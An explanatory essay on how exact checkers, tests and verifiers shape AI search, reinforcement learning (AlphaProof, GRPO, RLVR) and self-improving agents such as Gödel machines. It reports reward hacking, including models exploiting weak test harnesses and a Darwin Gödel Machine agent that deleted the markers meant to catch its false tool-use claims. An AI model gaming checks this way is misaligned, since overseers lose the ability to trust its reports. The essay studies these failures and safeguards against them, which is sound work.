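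A newer experiment, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), found the same pattern with far fewer attempts. On its 441 hard problems, a single attempt was right 24% of the time. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 60.3% with 8 attempts to 68.9% with 16. A selection method that relied on a trained verifier picked a right answer on 38% of the problems in both cases. With 16 attempts, it therefore failed to pick a right answer the model had found on 31% of the problems, and an exact checker would have recovered all of these.

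### How AlphaZero learns from the rules of a game

Repeated sampling is wasteful for answers with many steps, such as long Lean proofs, because one wrong step invalidates the whole attempt. A search that checks each step as it goes can avoid most of these failures, and its successes can also be used to train the model.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the model for most systems of this kind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with five steps:

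1. The program lists the legal moves. Its output format for chess has room for 4,672 moves, and it sets the probability of every illegal one to zero.
2. A neural network looks at the position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).
3. A tree search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation favours moves with a high value, a high probability and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the value of every move that led there.
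4. The program picks its move in proportion to how often the search visited each one.
5. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z. Training then moves v towards z, and p towards the search's shares of visits, π.

The last step minimizes this quantity, plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large:

> (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a), summed over the moves a

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The simulations show that A loses a piece three moves later, so the search visits A 150 times and B 520 times out of 800. Training pushes the network's probability for B towards 65%. Next time the network will propose B sooner, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

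The exact checks cover only which moves are legal and who won. The network's values are estimates, and a bad estimate can lead to a bad move, but it can't make a lost game count as a win.

The search greatly improves play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rated AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version for the game of Go, on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with the search.

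They also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Training on exact results from millions of games evidently worked better than training on human examples. Go is an ideal case, though, since a computer can generate and score games without human help.

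### From board games to Lean

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how AlphaProof applies each part of the same loop to proofs.

| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The board | The known facts and remaining goals in Lean |
| Move | One of a fixed list | A Lean command, or tactic, that the network writes |
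| Value | Expected result of the game | Estimated number of steps left |
| Exact check | The rules of the game | Lean runs every tactic and checks the finished proof |
| Practice | Games against itself | About 80 million formal statements |

Nobody can list every possible tactic, so the network writes a handful at each point. Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.

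Some tactics split a goal in two. To prove that n(n+1) is even for every whole number n, AlphaProof might consider even n and odd n separately. At each point it needs only one tactic that works, but after a split it has to prove both cases. If one case takes two steps and the other takes five, the value reflects the five steps. The search also concentrates on the case that looks harder, which makes sense because if either case can't be proved, work on the other is useless.

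While AlphaProof works on one case, it uses a private axiom to temporarily mark the others as proved. The search can take this shortcut because the standard version of Lean checks every finished proof, and a separate command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

A theorem prover needs many statements to practice on, whereas a chess program can practice endlessly from one starting position. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each problem and some 80 million statements in total. The final translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems and 64% of a sample of Putnam problems. Mistranslations do little harm in training. If "the sum of two odd numbers is even" is translated as "the sum of two odd numbers is odd", AlphaProof can still learn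 by disproving it.

A scheduler picks statements and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove each one. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, because AlphaProof learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard. Only successful attempts go into the training data. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search.

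When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it uses a language model to write hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network then trains on these variants and the original problem. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing, measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
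|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row shows about twice as many Putnam problems solved as the first, with 360,000 times as much computing. With an exact checker, a system can keep solving more problems as it uses more computing, but the amount needed can rise steeply. These figures exclude about 180,000 TPU-days used for translating the problems and for the main training.

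AlphaProof could also rule out many wrong answers quickly. For each 2024 Olympiad problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model proposed 500 candidates. With at most ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest problem of the competition. It eventually proved the right answer for all three problems.

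### Checking an identity, a set of tests or a score

DeepMind has also used search to discover algorithms, with checks of very different strength. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. A smaller problem shows the idea. Suppose a program needs the three quantities ac, bd and ad + bc. The obvious method uses four multiplications, but three are enough:

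> ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

The saving matters when a, b, c and d are themselves large matrices, because multiplying those takes much longer than adding them.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of problem into a game. The game starts with a table of all the products that the answer needs. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table, and the player wins when every entry is zero. A table of zeros means that the contributions of the chosen multiplications add up exactly to the original table, so the algorithm is correct for all matrices and needs no further proof.

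AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had used 49. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

Fawzi and colleagues allowed only a few coefficient values in each move, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and they acknowledge that this may exclude better algorithms. The exact check doesn't require this restriction, since it would work just as well with fractions. The check also doesn't measure speed, so to find fast algorithms for particular chips, they had to measure running times. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on another.

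AlphaDev writes short sorting programs one processor instruction at a time and relies on tests to check them. Its reward depends on whether the program sorts a set of test inputs correctly and on how short or fast it is (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). These tests can be as strong as a proof. Three values have only 13 possible relative orders, counting ties, so a program that only compares and moves values is correct if it sorts all 13. For programs that do arithmetic on large numbers, tests cover only a tiny sample of the inputs.

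AlphaDev found programs that sort three values with 17 instructions and five values with 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the best human programs. Its program for four values used the same number of instructions as the human one. LLVM's standard C++ library now includes all three. For lists of varying length, AlphaDev's programs were about 4% to 6% faster than the human ones.

One of AlphaDev's savings would be hard to find with local rewrite rules. The usual method for sorting three values includes a step that takes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev compares only A and B. Without that guarantee, the replacement would be wrong. If A, B and C were 5, 4 and 1, it would give 4 instead of 1. An optimizer limited to rewrite rules would need a rule with the precondition B ≤ C and a way to establish that it holds. AlphaDev tests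 the whole program, so it doesn't need a separate justification for this step.

AlphaEvolve applies the idea to a much wider range of tasks. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and an evolutionary search builds on the promising ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists its applications as scheduling work in data centres, simplifying chip circuits, making language model training more efficient, and working on problems in mathematics and computer science, including matrix multiplication.

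The strength of the guarantee depends on the evaluator. A claim about matrix multiplication can rest on an exact identity, as AlphaTensor's did. A scheduler's score reflects only the workloads used to measure it, so a high score doesn't prove that the scheduler will do well on future workloads.

Writing a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it led to valid solutions. For example, if someone wants to fit the largest possible circles into a square but forgets to forbid overlaps, the search will soon return overlapping circles with an excellent score.

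### Successors in 2026

AlphaEvolve has inspired several similar systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and others, including KernelFoundry, which applies evolutionary search to GPU programs.

AlphaProof has been harder to imitate. *NanoProof* (2026) presents an open-source prover that uses AlphaProof's search algorithm, but its developers lacked the computing power to use it fully, and the prover can't yet handle Olympiad or Putnam problems. This supports Hubert and colleagues' concession that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

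Other new provers rely more on general language models. In *LEVER* (2026), a model writes a whole Lean file, compiles it, fixes the errors and may leave the hardest lemmas for later. It can submit only the last version that Lean accepted. *OpenProver* (2026) describes a system that finds a proof in prose and then translates it into Lean, returning to the prose if Lean exposes a flaw. AxiomProver received a research problem in ordinary language, without the answer, and produced a formula, a Lean statement and a complete proof. Its developers say in *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) that they chose the problem because they thought Lean's library could already support it. This success therefore doesn't indicate how often the system would solve research problems in general.

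This approach has overtaken AlphaProof on competition mathematics. Aleph, one of the language-model systems described earlier, solved nearly all of PutnamBench, while AlphaProof solved little more than half of its Putnam problems even with 500 TPU-days per problem. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaProof was tested on only 189 of the problems and Aleph used a much newer language model. Still, strong results no longer seem to require a tree search over single tactics. Both systems rely on Lean to reject incorrect proofs.

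### Having a checker and being confined to it

Restricting a chess program to legal moves doesn't make it a weaker player, because an illegal move can't win a game. Restricting AlphaTensor to correct matrix multiplication algorithms is also harmless, because an incorrect one would be useless. In such domains the restriction is part of the task, so removing it wouldn't make the system more capable. The success of these programs is therefore weak evidence that an AI system that writes software or answers email could be confined with little loss of capability.

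The experiments with voting and trained verifiers compare the same attempts with and without an exact check, and they show a large benefit from the check. But that benefit comes from having a checker, which an unconfined system can also use. It can make the same 60 attempts, deliver whatever passes, and fall back on an unchecked answer if nothing does. If the checker is complete, every rejected attempt is wrong, so the fallback is nearly worthless and confinement sacrifices almost no capability.

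The free system gains when the checker can't verify a correct answer. If this happens on 20 of every 100 problems, a model that is right 5% of the time would solve one more problem by giving unchecked answers to those 20, while a model that is right 80% of the time would solve 16 more. The weaker model would also give 19 wrong answers, so a user who cares about errors might still prefer that it not answer.

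AlphaProof's developers often could not state Olympiad geometry problems in Lean because its library lacked many of the necessary concepts, such as a triangle's inscribed circle. More search would not have helped, so they needed a separate geometry system for the 2024 Olympiad.

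## Training language models on rewards a checker computes

A checker can also improve a model during training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores a language model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. AlphaProof and SuperCoder both learned from such rewards, and developers now routinely use them to improve models' mathematics and programming. After training, the developer can remove the checker and let the model attempt anything.

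### How the training works

A widely used version is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). One round has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. **Score.** The checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In mathematics, the checker usually compares the final answer with a known one. In programming, it runs tests.
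3. **Compare.** Each answer gets an *advantage*, A, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. **Update.** Training raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A cap keeps any single update from changing the model too much.

The advantage is:

> A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

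Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, because GRPO gives more weight to a rare success.

If none of the eight attempts is correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, since the rewards don't distinguish a near miss from nonsense. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of getting all eight wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardest problems therefore contribute least to training.

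### Whether training creates new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this kind of training makes existing ability more reliable without adding to it. They compared pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, with pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

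| Training with GRPO | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by five points. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256, so none of these algorithms clearly raised it. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, an untrained model could solve 23 and a trained version could solve 19, all among those 23.

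Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, because the checker compared only final answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The untrained model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 drops to 50%.

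Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, attribute part of this loss to group size. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, but only 2% use an unusual method that also works. A group of eight answers has an 84% chance of missing the unusual method while still containing both right and wrong answers, which the model needs in order to learn. The update makes the common methods more likely, which tends to take probability away from the unusual one. That hardly matters for this problem, but it could for another that only the unusual method solves. The chance of such an update is lower with groups of two (48%), from which the model often learns nothing, and with groups of 128 (8%), which usually include the unusual method. Large groups take a lot of computing, so Plyusov and colleagues kept groups of eight and reduced the weight of those with many correct answers.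 This raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

Cai and colleagues tried to teach models to solve problems they could not solve before. They ran three rounds of training on each of five small models. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems and continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5. Across the five models, the trained versions solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the originals had failed. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, though, so the trained models must have failed on 38 problems that the originals could solve.

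The stronger model's solutions may explain much of this improvement. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one, so the curriculum result doesn't contradict their claim about learning from a checker alone. Some of the results for ordinary RLVR in the same experiments fit that claim less well. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, although it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on another test from 73.6% to 55.4%.

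*Evolution strategies* avoid the narrowing without a teacher. This method makes several copies of a model, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and has a checker score the copies' answers. It then shifts the original's weights towards the changes that scored well. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues tested it on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026). In one set of experiments on school mathematics, models trained this way typically overtook those trained by reinforcement learning once they had more than two attempts. With enough attempts, some models given neither kind of training overtook their versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained by evolution strategies.

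For their larger models, Hayes and colleagues compared their results with models that other teams had trained. Ba, Zheng and colleagues controlled the comparison better in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) by giving GRPO and evolution strategies equal computing. After training on school mathematics, GRPO left models worse than the originals at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@16 and pass@32, but GRPO raised pass@1 more.

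The narrowing therefore seems to come mainly from how GRPO uses the rewards, and a different method can learn from the same checker without causing the narrowing. AlphaProof's training also extended what it could prove, but that training was on a far larger scale. Most of these experiments used small models and brief training, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

### Whether the gains reach work no checker can score

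A developer who allows only rewards that a checker can compute can't directly reward a model for giving good advice or writing a clear letter. How much this rule limits the model's capability depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves its other work.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this by training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on different types of prompt and with different sources of reward. Every run used the same training algorithm and 5,000 prompts. The reward came either from an exact check of the final answer or from a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The first two columns of scores show accuracy in mathematics and programming. The last two show win rates in open-ended conversation, as judged by another language model.

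| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

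Training a language model on mathematics with an exact checker improved its conversation scores 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. More checkable data might not close the gap, because another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on those tests.

In this experiment, a rule against reward models would have lowered the AlpacaEval score by 31 points and the Arena-Hard score by 15, and raised the MATH500 score by less than one point. The true loss in conversation could be smaller if the judge and the reward model share preferences that people don't. Longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain the gap, which was still 14 points on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for them. The benefit of mathematics training may also be smaller for a finished assistant. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet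 learned to hold a conversation, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer questions.

Training on checked answers can also make a model worse at other work. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, surveyed more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics in two ways. One was GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. The other was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Both methods relied on a checker, since the solutions used for fine-tuning had been filtered to remove those with incorrect final answers.

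GRPO raised the model's mathematics average from 27.7 to 53.8 and its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2. Fine-tuning raised the mathematics average to as much as 49.8 but lowered the other average to between 21.1 and 29.0, depending on the style of the solutions. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than GRPO did, which may be why the fine-tuned model lost other skills.

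This result is better evidence about forgetting than about work a program can't check, because a program can score all four of the other tests. They cover answering questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and recognizing false statements. Most of GRPO's gain came from the passage questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The score for following instructions barely changed.

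These gains may not come from the checker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, trained Qwen3-4B without checking any answers. Their program sorted the steps of the model's reasoning into types, drew a network of the transitions between them, and rewarded networks with tight clusters and short paths. The model averaged 72.2 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.7 after GRPO with correct answers and 64.5 before training. The same kind of reward also improved open-ended work, which has no answer key. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an experiment in which even random rewards greatly raised a model's mathematics scores. Some of the improvement in small experiments probably comes from the training process itself, so a rise in open-ended scores doesn't prove that the model learned something general from being rewarded for correct answers.

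### Checkers that reward wrong answers

When a checker accepts a wrong answer during training, the model is rewarded for the mistake. Random errors would largely average out, but a set of tests that misses a bug will miss it every time, so the model may learn to produce that bug.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in the share of answers the checker accepts while the share of correct answers falls. For example, suppose a checker accepts 35 of 100 programs before training, 30 of them correct, and 80 of 100 after training, 20 of them correct. The measured success rate has more than doubled, but the model has become worse at the task.

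*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempted bug fixes from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model. In 19.4% of them, the new code passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the bug report described. Language models wrote extra tests to catch such errors, but 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix, so adding them unchecked would have caused correct code to be rejected.

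The program that runs the tests can also have faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes one checker that runs only the tests a model can see and another that accepts printed text as evidence of success. A model could satisfy the first by memorizing the expected outputs and the second by printing them. The paper recommends attacking the checker with deliberately bad inputs before training starts.

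Zhang measured how much damage weak tests do by training two copies of a small programming model on the same 250 tasks. The training differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One copy had the original tests, about three per task, and the other had about a hundred new ones.

The weak tests inflated the first copy's reward by 8.4 percentage points. But when the stronger tests scored both copies on new tasks, the first did 0.2 points worse than the second, a difference indistinguishable from zero. An audit of the 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones found that 47.6% were definitely wrong. The stronger tests may have wrongly rejected the rest. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was the same at the start and end of training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. This was not reward hacking by the definition in *Verifier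 Errors in RLVR*, because both copies improved at the task during training. The results are consistent with a model that kept some of its old mistakes and didn't learn to exploit the tests, but they don't prove it.

Zhang stresses that this is reassuring only for small models and short training. The paper cites arithmetic experiments in which consistent false acceptances sometimes made training collapse. It also cites evidence that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, so a faulty checker could do harm well outside the tasks it scores.

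Some developers extend this kind of training to tasks without exact answers by having a language model grade each response against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference graders 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. Models exploited the stronger grader less, but throughout training it credited responses for meeting some criteria that the panel judged unmet. Such graders make more tasks available for training, but their approval doesn't prove that an answer is right.

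### Removing the checker or keeping it as a gate

Removing the checker after training eliminates the coverage loss, because the model can attempt tasks that no checker can score, but it also removes any guarantee that an answer is correct. After 450 steps of training, the model that Yue and colleagues tested still got 72% of problems wrong on a single attempt, and a user without a checker could not have been certain which ones.

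The same experiment allows a rough comparison between using a checker in training and using it as a gate. Training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 18 points. Giving the untrained model 256 attempts and delivering only an answer that passed the check would have raised it by 59 points, with no wrong final answers. The comparison is biased towards the gate, because the gate needs up to 256 times as much computing for each problem and the checker had the correct answers, which nobody has for a new problem. Checking a proof in Lean or a program against its specification doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, so a gate is more practical for proofs and verified code.

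A developer can use both, but the best kind of training depends on whether the gate will stay in place. Without a gate, only the first answer matters, so GRPO's larger gains in pass@1 are worth having. With a gate and a large budget for attempts, the 450 steps of GRPO would have lowered the share of problems solved from 69.1% to 63.9%. Evolution strategies, or GRPO with less weight on easy problems, would suit that system better.

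Flaws in the checker also matter more when it screens outputs for users than when it computes training rewards. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests made almost no difference to what the model could do after training. If the same tests had been used to screen programs, the wrong programs that passed would have reached users.

Using one imperfect checker both to train a model and to gate its output adds another risk. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and the checker accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted programs are then correct. If training teaches the model to exploit the checker's weaknesses, so that half of the wrong programs pass, the figure falls to 67%. A developer who measured the checker's reliability before training would overestimate the safety of the finished system. Keeping a separate set of tests for the gate reduces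 this risk. A sound proof checker has no such weaknesses, though the specification for the program may have some.

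## Self-improving systems that must prove each change

The checkers described so far test a model's outputs, even when training uses the results to change the model. A stricter rule would require a proof that each change to the system is an improvement. The best-known design that follows this rule is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that researchers had struggled to build a feasible version until language-model agents arrived, but those agents drop or weaken the proof requirement.

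### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that acts on the world and one that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. That function is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A rewrite happens in four steps:

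1. **Build proofs.** The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs line by line. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something they observe in the machine's memory.
2. **Propose a rewrite.** These programs can also write a candidate called *switchprog*, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.
3. **Prove the target theorem.** This theorem states that switching at a particular time t gives higher expected utility than not switching:

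> u(switch at t) > u(do not switch at t)

4. **Switch.** If time t has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to *switchprog*.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the current code would earn 60 points if it never changed, and a rewrite would earn 90. If further search would lead to a different rewrite and a total of 100, the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, so the machine keeps searching, whereas a greedy system would accept the first rewrite and earn 90.

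Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal. The claim requires a formal utility function and consistent axioms, and it holds in the real world only if the axioms are also true. Even then, the rewrite is optimal only relative to what the existing searcher would go on to find, so there may be a better rewrite that the machine would never reach.

The search can also be extremely slow. It gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of its time. If the language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the search may need about 10²³ steps, which would take 3 million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber's design still counts as optimal in order of complexity, because the factor of 10²⁰ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine may replace the slow search, but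 it must first use that search to find a proof that justifies the change.

Some proofs are easy. If pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, the machine can quickly prove that it should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. But it must ignore any change it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This reply seems too hasty, since engineers routinely improve software by relying on tests rather than proofs.

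### The Löbian obstacle

The lever is an easy case partly because the machine can prove exactly what its new code will do. A more capable successor would choose actions that the original can't predict. Suppose an agent acts only when a formal system T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule:

1. The agent must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
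2. It doesn't know which actions the successor will take, only that T will prove each of them safe. So for every action a, it must prove "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe."
3. Löb's theorem (1955) says that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S.
4. The agent can therefore complete step 2 only if T proves that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Such a T would be useless.

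By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem follows from this. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add the axiom "S is false" to T. The enlarged system can deduce that T doesn't prove S, which is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. Since adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T already proves S.

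Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for *tiling agents*, which build successors that share their properties. Several remedies avoid the obstacle by giving something up. For example, the successor can use weaker axioms, which a stronger system can often prove sound, but each generation can then prove less than the last.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent search for proofs but not act. The first agent would decide what to do with the proofs. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean protecting part of the code from rewriting. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead looks for axioms about knowledge and belief from which Löb's theorem can't be derived.

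Another option is to accept less than certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) similarly finds it plausible that a system for making heuristic estimates could trust itself. But small risks of error accumulate over many generations. If each generation independently has a 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that 1,000 in a row are sound is 37%.

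### Dropping the proof

A more basic problem for practical systems is that nobody knows how to prove that an ordinary change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) calls such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new testing tool that seems sure to help a coding agent may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

Their system therefore tests changes instead of proving them. Like AlphaEvolve, it runs an evolutionary search over programs, but the programs are coding agents that edit their own code. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

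The table shows the results after 80 rounds. The underlying language model never changed during the search, so the gains come from better tools and ways of working, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. The last three rows show how the finished agents performed with models or tasks not used in their search.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
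| Polyglot (full benchmark) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Selecting agents by test score somewhat exaggerates progress. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks weren't generally easier. The best agent was probably either lucky on those tasks or too closely adapted to them.

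Accepting lower-scoring agents also helped. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A rule that every change must raise the score would have rejected both. The system did worse when it kept only its latest agent, and also when the first agent made all the changes.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiments. But an appendix on hallucination describes a clear case of cheating. The system was supposed to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used, and one agent improved its score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims.

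These results suggest an upper limit on how much capability a proof requirement would have sacrificed in this one experiment. A system that found no provable improvement would have stayed at 20% on SWE-bench, 30 points below the Darwin Gödel Machine. One that found some would have fallen less far behind, unless the proof search used up too much computing. A single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks without any proofs. The actual loss is unknown because nobody has run a system of comparable scope that had to prove each change as a control.

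Later systems have mostly extended the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by evaluating whole lines of descent. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that generates changes, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Statistical certificates

Other researchers have restored a weaker guarantee. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a gate, SGM, that accepts a change only after a statistical test against the current version. The permitted chance of a false acceptance shrinks with each test:

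> chance of wrongly accepting on test k ≤ δ / (k(k + 1))

These limits add up to δ, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. If δ is 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth. The guarantee covers only performance on one declared measure, so it doesn't extend to the machine's whole future or imply global optimality. The system also can't rewrite the evaluator, the test data or the record of its error budget. That restriction would have prevented the trick with the markers if the markers were part of the protected evaluator.

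In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used the gate to adjust the settings of a numerical integration program. A quick screening test alone accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM accepted none, and its final settings solved slightly more tasks (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at a constant 5% level did equally well with fewer evaluations, so this experiment shows no benefit from the shrinking limits.

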